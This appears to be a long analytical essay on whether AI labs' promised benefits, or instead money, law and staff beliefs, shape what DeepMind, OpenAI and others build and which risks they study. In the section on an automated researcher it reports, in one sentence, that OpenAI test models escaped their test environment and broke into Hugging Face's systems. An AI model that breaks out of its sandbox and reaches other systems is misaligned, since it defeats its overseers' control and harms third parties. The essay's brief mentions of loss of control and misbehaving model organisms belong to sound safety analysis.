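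OpenAI has allowed for exceptions. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might limit access to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. The second option is close to Hassabis's plan for general AI. OpenAI took the first option with Astra, delaying parts of the model's development and release and at first planning to offer advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of a gradual release in early September. By the end of the month, OpenAI was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

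The government has also asked for a staged release. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

In 2019, each stage of a release was a larger model that anyone could download. In 2026, the stages are often groups of people, and some groups get abilities that others don't. This makes misuse harder, but it also limits the strongest abilities to the fewest people, and Altman wants wide access to prevent that concentration. He foresaw this conflict in *Our principles*, where he imagines periods when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience.

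### Which dangers follow from the promise

*Our principles* and *Built for broad benefit* cover six main risks between them, and wide access affects each differently.

| Risk | What OpenAI's leaders write | How wide access affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | A few companies could control superintelligence | Wide access is their proposed cure |
| New pathogens | Very capable models may make them easier to create, so society needs defences that work against any pathogen | More people could get dangerous help |
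| Cyberattacks | Defenders should quickly use AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure | Both attackers and defenders gain |
| Local harms | OpenAI has a responsibility to minimise them | More use creates more occasions for harm |
| Corrosive effects on society | OpenAI should avoid them | Effects on a whole society are likelier with many users |
| Loss of human control | AI must stay subject to human control, and automating everything would be dangerous | A lab could lose control of a model it never released |

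Concentrated power is the danger most closely tied to the promised benefit, as it was for Zuckerberg. Hassabis's essay also mentions pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control, so those dangers do little to distinguish the two theories of benefit.

Local harms are more revealing. Altman includes a category for them, while Hassabis's essay doesn't cover harms to users. The causal chain predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. Altman explains the threats from pathogens and cyberattacks and proposes defences. He gives local harms part of a sentence and no example, even though people were already suing OpenAI over harm to users. Others in the organisation had been more specific. A month earlier, Bret Taylor, who chairs the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company, listed children and young people first in the foundation's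 resilience work (Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

### Whether releases feed a race

Each release also shows rivals what is possible and what sells. If they hurry to catch up, new models arrive faster, and society gets less time to adapt to each one than iterative deployment was meant to provide.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI feared that AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Desmarais notes that *Our principles* doesn't repeat this promise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, says the promise still applies because the agreements that allowed the restructuring require the company to adopt the Charter. By 2024, however, OpenAI had come to see the competition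 it inspired as a benefit, writing that its pursuit of leadership could inspire other organisations to advance the mission.

A defender of early release can reply that rivals would have built the models anyway. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large. Hassabis says DeepMind had systems like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. This is good evidence that holding a model back doesn't stop others from building one. It is weaker evidence that releasing a model doesn't speed them up, since ChatGPT's popularity gave companies a commercial reason to hurry that a private model would not have.

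OpenAI's other reply is that labs can coordinate. In 2023, it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, including an unsafe race, outweighed the benefits. Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of competition "hard to escape" and want an international organisation that could slow frontier development. In September 2026, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting. A few days later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it. Any pause would need rivals to agree, and the objection stands if they don't.

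### The loss of the word "safely"

Critics also doubt that OpenAI still promises safety. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements that OpenAI's nonprofit had to include in its annual tax returns from 2016 to 2024. In 2016, OpenAI wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and spread the benefits widely, without needing to make a financial return. In 2021, its mission became to develop and deploy safe AI itself. The 2022 version added that its AI would "safely" benefit humanity. The mission statement in the 2024 return, filed in late 2025, is one sentence that doesn't mention safety: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

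OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, though all the earlier filings mentioned safe AI technology. The 2024 version dropped every reference to safety and to being free from having to make money. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly writes that every filing before 2024 contained "safely".

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, sees the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. He also thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

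OpenAI says it rephrased its mission in 2019 to serve the same goal, which it planned to achieve mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The short version was years old when it reached the tax return, so its appearance there is weak evidence that OpenAI suddenly changed its goals. OpenAI also says this work continues. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls alignment research "central to our mission" and reports a two-week pause in some training. Not For Private Gain cites court testimony that the nonprofit's safety committee has formally requested two delays to models. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denies this and says the research leaders for catastrophic risks report to its head of safety.

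Delays cost a company money, so they are better evidence of its priorities than a sentence in a tax return. But the sentence may still matter, because the restructuring agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. This keeps shareholders' profits out of the decision, but directors must still decide what "benefits all of humanity" requires, and a director who believes strongly in wide access could count an early release as a benefit in itself.

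### An automated researcher

OpenAI aims to give everyone a personal AI and to speed up science, among other goals. The first goal Altman and Pachocki list is an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The OpenAI Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, with Alzheimer's among its first subjects. Altman connects personal AI to faster science by arguing that people with easy access to powerful AI will discover new science themselves.

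The automated researcher fits less well with iterative deployment. It would do much of its work inside the company, where public use can't reveal its flaws. Dangerous behaviour can also start there. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An automated researcher could also make each new model arrive sooner or be a bigger advance on the last. OpenAI warned in 2023 that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that a slower transition would be easier to make safe.

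Altman and Pachocki answer that alignment is a hard research problem, and that their researchers will need to work with AI systems to solve it fast enough. If so, the safety of the products the public uses would depend heavily on AI systems whose work most users never see.

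## The case that money, law and staff beliefs decide

Hassabis and Altman explain their labs' choices by the good they hope to do, but a sceptic can explain the same choices by money, law and staff beliefs. On this view, a lab builds what it can pay for, guards against what could get it sued or banned, and studies what its researchers already worried about when they arrived. The sceptic sees the promised benefit as a story that makes these choices sound planned. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its purpose, then observes that such companies are private businesses with an incentive to beat competitors, whatever they declare.

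The sceptic can accept that the labs mean what they say. Altman could sincerely want everyone to have AI, and OpenAI might still have made the same decisions if he didn't. The question is whether a lab with the same investors, laws and staff would have acted differently if it had promised something else.

### Revenue and competition

Open-ended science is expensive, and someone has to fund it until it earns money. Google did that for DeepMind. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, credits Google's cash with freeing DeepMind's scientists to make major discoveries without worrying as much about revenue. OpenAI, which has no such parent, was testing advertisements and projecting losses of $14 billion for 2026. When Axios asked Hassabis whether he felt pressure to make money from things like ads, he said there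 was no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions".

A sceptic would say that if OpenAI and DeepMind had had each other's funding, they might have adopted each other's philosophies too. OpenAI's move into products to raise money lends this some support. Revenue does less to explain why DeepMind gave away the AlphaFold structures instead of selling access to them. Perhaps only a lab with a rich parent company could afford to do this, but that doesn't explain why DeepMind chose to.

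Competition also affects how much companies spend on safety, but it doesn't always reduce it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to model a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In this analysis, competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

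Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider could spend $10 million to make its model give fewer harmful answers. The improvement would be worth $15 million to the firms that use the model, but the provider could recover only $8 million through higher prices. It would lose $2 million on an improvement worth more than it costs. The same reasoning suggests that a lab will neglect harms to people who aren't paying customers, whether it has promised medicines or a personal assistant.

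### Legal liability and regulation

The law can make a danger expensive for a lab that would otherwise ignore it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven AI model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, for the risks their makers discussed between 2022 and 2025. Hate speech, illegal content and malicious use came up often, while addiction and *deskilling* (losing abilities by relying on AI) got little attention.

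Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies prioritise risks that regulations already cover, because violations can lead to fines or exclusion from a market. They also suggest a reason unrelated to law or promises. A reviewer can recognise a violent image by looking at it, but might have to follow someone's conversations for months to recognise dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception, and their keyword search can't distinguish between the explanations.

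Liability can also discourage a lab from learning about a danger. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company demonstrably knew how its product might be unsafe. For example, Birch, the invented chatbot company, might respond to the risk of emotional dependence by adding a reminder to take breaks, but decide not to study that risk because its lawyers advise against it.

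Governments could use liability to direct labs' attention more deliberately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses requiring the most advanced AI companies to carry insurance, so that insurers would enforce minimum precautions against catastrophes. Under such a rule, even a lab that cared only about its premiums would have to take precautions against catastrophes such as a pandemic.

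### What the staff already believed

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic promise somewhat different things, but Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in founding all three. This shared worry could explain why Hassabis and Altman both write about pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control even though they disagree about how AI will do the most good.

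Staff beliefs could also explain why labs pay less attention to everyday harms, if AI researchers in general find them less urgent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. When the examples of safety research included more frequent but less severe problems, such as biased decisions, that share hardly changed, but fewer experts said the priority should be "much more". This suggests that they find such problems less urgent, though their stated priorities may not match what they work on.

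Researchers can also take their concerns from one lab to another. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control and used AI to help with the research. After OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, Leike said he would continue AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. His choice of topic evidently depended more on what he thought was important than on OpenAI's promise. But his beliefs alone didn't decide what either lab studied, since OpenAI had employed him to do this work and Anthropic had to want it too.

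### Which safety research pays

Delaney and colleagues make the most systematic version of the sceptic's argument. They wanted to know which safety research would need government or charitable funding because companies had little reason to do it. They collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. Labs keep some research private, so the team also considered how each kind of work would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

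Their reasoning is easiest to follow for a few kinds of research:

| Research | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models on people's ratings of their answers | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer replies that break the law | Chatbots become much more helpful |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Lets a company argue credibly that its models are safe | Governments increasingly require tests | May reveal how to make models more capable |
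| Stopping AI from seeking power | Little benefit while the danger seems distant | Hard to regulate, since many ways of gaining power are legal | Could make AI agents less capable |
| Building small models that misbehave on purpose, to study them | Could alarm the public | Could prompt new rules or create liability | Little, because the models are simple |
| Preventing harm when AI systems interact | Hard to tell whose system was at fault | Hard to regulate for the same reason | Valuable as more agents work together |

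Training on people's ratings began as a safety technique and turned out to be good for business, so a profit-seeking company would want to improve it. Models built to misbehave, which researchers call *model organisms*, have much less commercial appeal. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms and interactions between AI systems. They expected more work on honesty, because people would find an honest AI more useful.

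Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of this analysis. They couldn't tell how a general wish to reduce AI risk would lead a company to choose one kind of research over another, and they thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. Both reasons are sensible, but an analysis that leaves out values can't show that incentives matter more than values.

Because of this omission, Delaney and colleagues' analysis explains what the labs have in common better than how they differ. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. All three labs wanted good reputations and faced possible rules about explaining AI decisions, so those incentives can't easily explain why Anthropic did so much more of this work. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history might be the reason.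 They also say that Anthropic might continue to study model organisms, even though this work seems to go against companies' incentives in general.

It also covers only large-scale risks, so it can't show whether the same incentives lead labs to neglect emotional dependence. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, so someone who already knows which topics are popular could find a plausible incentive for almost any of them.

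### What sponsors do in other industries

Evidence from older industries is less open to this objection, because other researchers have compared what companies fund with what other sponsors fund. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry money affects the questions that researchers ask. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) reports that 19 of the studies showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. For example, medical companies tend to fund work on drugs and devices, and food companies prefer to study single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise.

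Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries to describe how companies set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. In the remaining ten, researchers described their own experiences. Industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied work. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should help choose topics, and their views tended to match whether they accepted its money.

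*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a separate study by Fabbri and colleagues, who found that 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Research on exercise can be sound and still draw attention away from what the sponsor sells. *The intersections of industry* also describes a 2006 overview of drug trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Delaney and colleagues worry that AI labs could similarly design safety tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass.

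The comparison has limits even within medicine. A company may fund researchers who already share its interests, in which case a difference between sponsors doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some investigators have found no significant distortion of academic research agendas from commercialisation. It also warns that surveys and interviews may miss influences that the researchers haven't noticed.

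AI labs differ from these sponsors in two ways. They employ many of their safety researchers directly, so they may influence the choice of questions more than an outside sponsor could. Their leaders also warn the public that their own products could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas drinks companies don't usually give such warnings about sugar. A food company that funds research on exercise instead of processed food is most like an AI lab that studies malicious users instead of harm from ordinary use. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, is a fault in the product itself. The food industry's example therefore better explains why a lab might neglect dependence than why it would study misalignment.

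### Large companies without a lab's promise

A sceptic could also look at companies that have never promised to cure disease with AI or give everyone a superintelligent assistant. If these companies worry about the same risks as the labs, the labs' promises may do little to explain their worries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They used a language model to find statements about 24 AI risks, and people checked the classifications for each company.

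Of the 100 largest companies, 35% acknowledged the risk of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and only 6% acknowledged overreliance or unsafe use, the category that includes emotional dependence. Companies acknowledged discrimination most often, at 41%. Saeri and colleagues counted a risk as acknowledged if a company recognised that it existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response. Seventy-one companies reported some kind of precaution, but they rarely linked it clearly to a particular risk.

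Thirteen of the 100 companies, including Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose AI. Subtracting them gives figures for the companies that don't:

| Companies in the largest 100 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Overreliance and unsafe use |
|---|---|---|
| 13 developers of general-purpose AI | 8 (62%) | 3 (23%) |
| 87 other companies | 27 (31%) | 3 (3%) |

The other companies have the same imbalance as the developers, and theirs is larger. What the companies wrote makes this weaker evidence for the sceptic than it first seems. PepsiCo's annual report warns that AI could help attackers create new malware, a threat to PepsiCo that would be relevant to investors even if the company never used AI. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, covers the risk that Google's own models could automate a cyberattack on someone else. Saeri and colleagues put both statements in the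 same category. Many of the 87 companies also have no chatbot on which a customer could become dependent, so it is not surprising that they don't mention dependence.

The results better support the narrower claim that a document's purpose affects which risks appear in it. American companies must disclose risks to their business to investors in annual reports, which were the most common type of document in the study. None of the largest 100 companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power. Meta was among them, but a few months after the researchers collected the documents, Zuckerberg published the essay, written for the public, that treats concentrated power as the greatest danger.

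Companies were also more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts had judged their sector more vulnerable to it. This favours the causal chain, since it suggests that exposure to a danger may help a company notice it. The developers' higher figure for overreliance also fits, but it represents only three companies, and developers acknowledged more risks of almost every kind. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not publicly listed.

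### How a promise can become a cause

A defender of the original claim can accept that money, law and staff beliefs matter and reply that promises help to produce them. DeepMind's founders had their two-step plan four years before Google bought the company in 2014, so Google's money can explain how they kept going, but not why they chose that plan. Axios reports that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman later persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent again. Hoffman presumably thought their goals were worth funding. But the promise and the money it attracted were not enough to overcome Google's interests as owner, and after three years of work by lawyers and bankers, DeepMind still belonged to Google.

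Promises also attract employees. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company hire the best people, and those people will bring their worries with them. Someone who wants to cure diseases is more likely to apply to a lab that talks about curing diseases. If that person later notices a dangerous use of a drug model, the discovery came from their own beliefs, but the lab's promise helped bring them to the lab.

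A promise can also make it easier to refuse money. Suppose Birch's growth team wants the chatbot to message lonely users every evening. An employee who objects can cite the company's promise to help people pursue their own goals, and managers then have to explain how the messages fit that promise. They may still send the messages, but the employee has a stronger argument than personal distaste, especially if the promise has legal force, as OpenAI's mission does when its directors decide on safety.

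This reply makes the claim about promises harder to test, since a defender could trace almost any investor or employee back to a promise. Useful evidence has to come from cases where the explanations predict different outcomes. If a lab suddenly needs revenue and changes what it builds while its promise stays the same, money is the better explanation. If two labs face the same laws and similar commercial pressures but notice different dangers, their promises might be the reason, unless their staff already differed over those dangers.

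| Evidence | If promises steer labs | If money decides | If law decides | If staff beliefs decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Labs with different promises build different things | Labs build what sells, unless a rich owner pays for something else | Labs delay or avoid products that could bring penalties | Labs build what their founders and senior researchers think matters |
| Safety rules | Rules cover dangers that arise on the lab's route to its promised benefit | Rules cover dangers that could drive away customers or investors | Rules follow legal requirements and change with them | Rules cover what the founders feared, even before any evidence |
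| Research | Topics follow the lab's own products and users | Labs favour safety work that also improves products | Labs favour work that helps them comply and avoid work that creates liability | Topics move when researchers change jobs |
| Reactions to incidents | Labs respond faster to harms their promised route has taught them to recognise | Labs respond when they could lose business | Labs respond to lawsuits and regulators | Labs respond faster to incidents that confirm existing worries |

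## Whether labs build what their promise implies

The first causal link runs from the benefit a lab promises to the capabilities it builds. DeepMind is the best test of this link, because Hassabis has promised much the same thing since 2010 while commercial pressure on the lab has grown enormously. If the promise shapes what the lab builds, its projects should have changed less than its circumstances have.

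### DeepMind before and after the merger

For its first 13 years, DeepMind chose most of its projects with little regard for revenue. It built programs that mastered Atari games and Go, then turned to protein folding. In The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, describes the old strategy as a focus on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. DeepMind also did some work for Google, such as making its data centres more efficient, but this led to no new businesses. Cai writes in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Hassabis worked against some efforts that could have brought new revenue to Google's parent, Alphabet. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

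In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, gave his staff a broader reason, saying he expected the new unit to produce research and products that would improve billions of lives, transform industries and advance science. He also added a vice-president of product to his leadership team. He later told Fortune (2026) that having two groups had been getting complicated, especially given the computing power they needed. According to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*, the merged lab's new focus was large multimodal models, which handle images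 and sound as well as text.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| General systems | Programs that learned to play games; language models that the public couldn't use | Gemini, which runs in Google's search engine, chatbot app and developer tools |
| Scientific tools | AlphaFold 2 and its free database; control of the hot plasma in a fusion reactor | AlphaFold 3; AlphaGenome, which interprets DNA; GNoME, which predicts new crystals |
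| Organisation of science | Teams that each worked on one grand challenge | More researchers build systems on Gemini that help scientists in many fields |
| Publishing | Open publication attracted academics | A six-month delay for some papers on generative AI |

The scientific work survived the merger, and the list of tools grew. But Hassabis's case for putting science first assumed that discoveries reach everyone, and the publishing delay fits badly with that assumption. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, attributes the delay to Google's wish to keep useful research from competitors. The delay covers generative AI, not biology, but it shows the lab treating some of its knowledge as a commercial asset, which it declined to do with the AlphaFold structures.

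### The cost of AlphaFold and the cost of a chatbot

Spending seems an obvious measure of how much each project matters to a lab, which a list of projects doesn't show. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* uses spending to argue that the commercial race has drawn AI away from science. It compares the cost of training AlphaFold 2 with OpenAI's spending on *inference*, or running a trained model to answer users.

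DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Dubach counts 128 chips, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports 128 TPU cores, which is 64 chips at two cores each. Dubach also prices each TPU at roughly $32 an hour, which is probably far too high, because Google used to charge $32 an hour for a block of 32 cores, or $1 per core.

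| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlphaFold 2, at $1 per core-hour | 128 cores × 264 hours × $1 | About $34,000 |
| Training AlphaFold 2, at $32 per core-hour | 128 cores × 264 hours × $32 | About $1.1 million |
| One day of OpenAI's inference in 2024 | $2.3 billion ÷ 365 | About $6.3 million |

At the lower price, training AlphaFold 2 cost about as much as eight minutes of OpenAI's inference, and even at the higher price, about as much as four hours.

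The comparison leaves out much of AlphaFold's cost, including DeepMind's spending on salaries, failed experiments and the computing that predicted 200 million structures. Biologists had already borne the largest cost by working out the 150,000 or so structures in AlphaFold's training data. At a low estimate of $100,000 each, those structures would have cost $15 billion.

Still, the example explains why a lab's spending can understate how much it cares about science. A scientific tool may need one training run and a limited number of predictions, whereas a chatbot uses computing power every time somebody asks it a question. Suppose a lab assigns 50 of its best researchers to science and 50 to a chatbot, and the scientists use $20 million of computing a year while the chatbot uses $2 billion. Science gets half the researchers but about 1% of the computing. If the chatbot's use then doubles,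 science's share falls to about 0.5%, even though the lab's priorities haven't changed.

This excuse applies only to narrow tools. A lab that wants a general model to do science may need as much computing power as it would for any commercial product. Dubach himself concludes that progress in AI for science depended on who worked on what, and that money was never the bottleneck.

### Where the AlphaFold researchers went

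By that measure, DeepMind changed course. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that the lab had broken up the AlphaFold team and reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. Some moved to projects built around Gemini, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. Kohli told the newspaper that "the strategy has evolved," according to The Decoder.

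But most of those destinations are still scientific, and a team may reasonably break up once it has solved its problem. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold 2 dominated in 2020, says the decision doesn't surprise him. DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success, and it succeeded. Moult adds that related problems remain unsolved, such as predicting how proteins switch between shapes. Other groups now work on these with their own versions of AlphaFold. Hassabis's idea of root-node problems also implies that a lab should move on after solving one.

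John Jumper's move to coding tools is harder to reconcile with the promise. Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, and his colleague Jonas Adler joined a team called Code Strike earlier in 2026, which Google had assembled to improve its AI coding tools. Many root-node problems remained unsolved, but Google had Jumper working on catching up with Anthropic. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed.

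Data on the whole lab show a different trend. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information. Over the past year, DeepMind's technical staff shifted toward robotics and machine learning for science, and away from language models. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left, but only 15.6% of those who joined.

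This is a loss of share and not necessarily of people, though Nolan calls it a net loss. By the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left. At that rate, about 19 of these specialists would leave and 31 would arrive for every 100 departures overall. DeepMind therefore seems to have still been recruiting for science while it pushed Gemini. The figures may also reflect what applicants wanted, since a language-model researcher could get valuable stock at Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

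### Why Google was late to coding

Google badly needed Code Strike's help. Gemini 3 led the field in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. In May 2026, Google promised to release its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date and another in July, and still had not released the model by early August. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) put Google's models about six months behind the best ones at coding.

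One explanation is that Hassabis cared more about science and *world models*, which learn to predict how physical surroundings behave, such as where a dropped ball will roll. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, suggested this on social media the day Hassabis stepped down, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. If Shipper is right, the promise shaped what DeepMind built, and Google's business suffered as a result.

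Shipper was guessing from outside, but Cai's reporting gives the guess some support. DeepMind pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and two people familiar with Gemini's development said limited computing power and disagreements among its many leaders had left fewer resources for areas such as coding. When computing power is scarce, a world-model experiment may take some that a coding team could have used, but Cai doesn't report anyone saying this happened. Narrow scientific tools may also have used too little computing power to affect coding, judging by how little was needed to train AlphaFold.

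The timing also makes it hard to blame Hassabis's preferences. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that a DeepMind engineer traced many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025. By then Hassabis had long since handed management of Gemini to his deputies, and Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development, or was about to. Hassabis's absence might still have contributed to them, since nobody below him could easily settle disputes between project leaders.

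People inside and outside Google have offered several other explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Google was busy defending search and competing with ChatGPT | DeepMind staff said so to both Fortune and Axios | The staff are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets |
| Google had no popular product for developers, so it lacked data on how they work | Pichai gave this reason himself | It doesn't explain why Google hadn't built such a product |
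| Google divided its effort | It had about half a dozen coding products, and several divisions were working on AI coding | Google was already large and divided when Gemini 3 took the lead |
| Engineers couldn't use the best tools | Google banned most staff from using rivals' coding tools | Some DeepMind teams used Claude Code anyway |
| Researchers were tired or leaving | Staff described burnout and anger over a military contract | The best-known departures came after Google had fallen behind, and Google denies that morale caused the delays |

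The explanation about search and chat has the best support. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), an employee who worked on training models said that Google hadn't made coding agents a priority as it raced to defend search from ChatGPT. On this account, DeepMind fell behind because Google was protecting search and missed the importance of coding agents, and DeepMind's promise to solve scientific problems had little to do with it.

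Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* reports that Pichai attributes the lag to Google having few products that gave it feedback from programmers, whereas Anthropic could learn from its relationship with Cursor, a popular code editor. When a programmer rejects a model's change to a large program and writes a better one, the lab can learn from the correction. This suggests that causation can also run in the other direction, with the users a lab already has shaping the capabilities it builds next.

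OpenAI, a product-first lab, made a similar mistake, which is another reason not to blame Google's delay on its focus on science. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman admits that OpenAI had also been behind. Its models did very well in programming competitions but had never been exposed to a real company's messy code, and OpenAI got serious about the problem only in the middle of 2025. Brockman said OpenAI had since caught up, so the length of Google's delay may owe more to its divided organisation and shortage of computing power.

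The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) gives two reasons why falling behind on coding hurt Google so much. Keith Zhai, a start-up founder, called coding the easiest way to make money from AI. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, said that a company that wins at coding gets the data it needs to build better models the next year. A lab that wanted only to cure diseases would also have reason to want that data, so it is difficult to call coding a purely commercial choice.

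### Hassabis steps aside and Dean leaves

Google announced on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis would hand over the role of Google DeepMind CEO to Kavukcuoglu and become chair. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving and starting Discovery Loop with three colleagues. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that aren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, so it was still funding some of this research, though it no longer employed the scientists doing it.

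Google's promise hardly changed. In June, McDowell had found Hassabis still pursuing "the ultimate tool for science", and in August Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to benefit humanity was the same. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu then described his main task as delivering the plan for Gemini. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had been urging key staff since the spring to commit fully to Gemini.

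The next large model matched those priorities. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google first gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and released it widely two weeks later. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists some scientific uses, including a version of a quantum chemistry program that runs 2.3 times as fast, but most of its examples come from software and business.

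We would expect this pattern if labs choose what to build for financial reasons. Google's revenue had grown by 24%, but Albergotti notes that its spending on data centres and other equipment had pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004. Pressure from rivals and investors explains the new emphasis better than a change in Google's views about science.

Hassabis's own choices fit the promise much better. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in running a technology company. In his part of the message he and Pichai wrote, he said he would devote more effort to Isomorphic. He chose science when he could no longer easily combine it with the race over Gemini, and Google put someone else in charge of Gemini.

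### OpenAI drops video and turns to research

OpenAI faced a similar shortage of computing power, and in the spring of 2026 it gave up a popular kind of product, video generation. When Kantrowitz asked why a company that seemed to be winning with consumers would do this, Brockman said that OpenAI lacked the computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Sora, its video model, also has a different design from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have had to keep improving both. It kept its image generator, which is built like GPT, and continued its research on Sora for use in robots.

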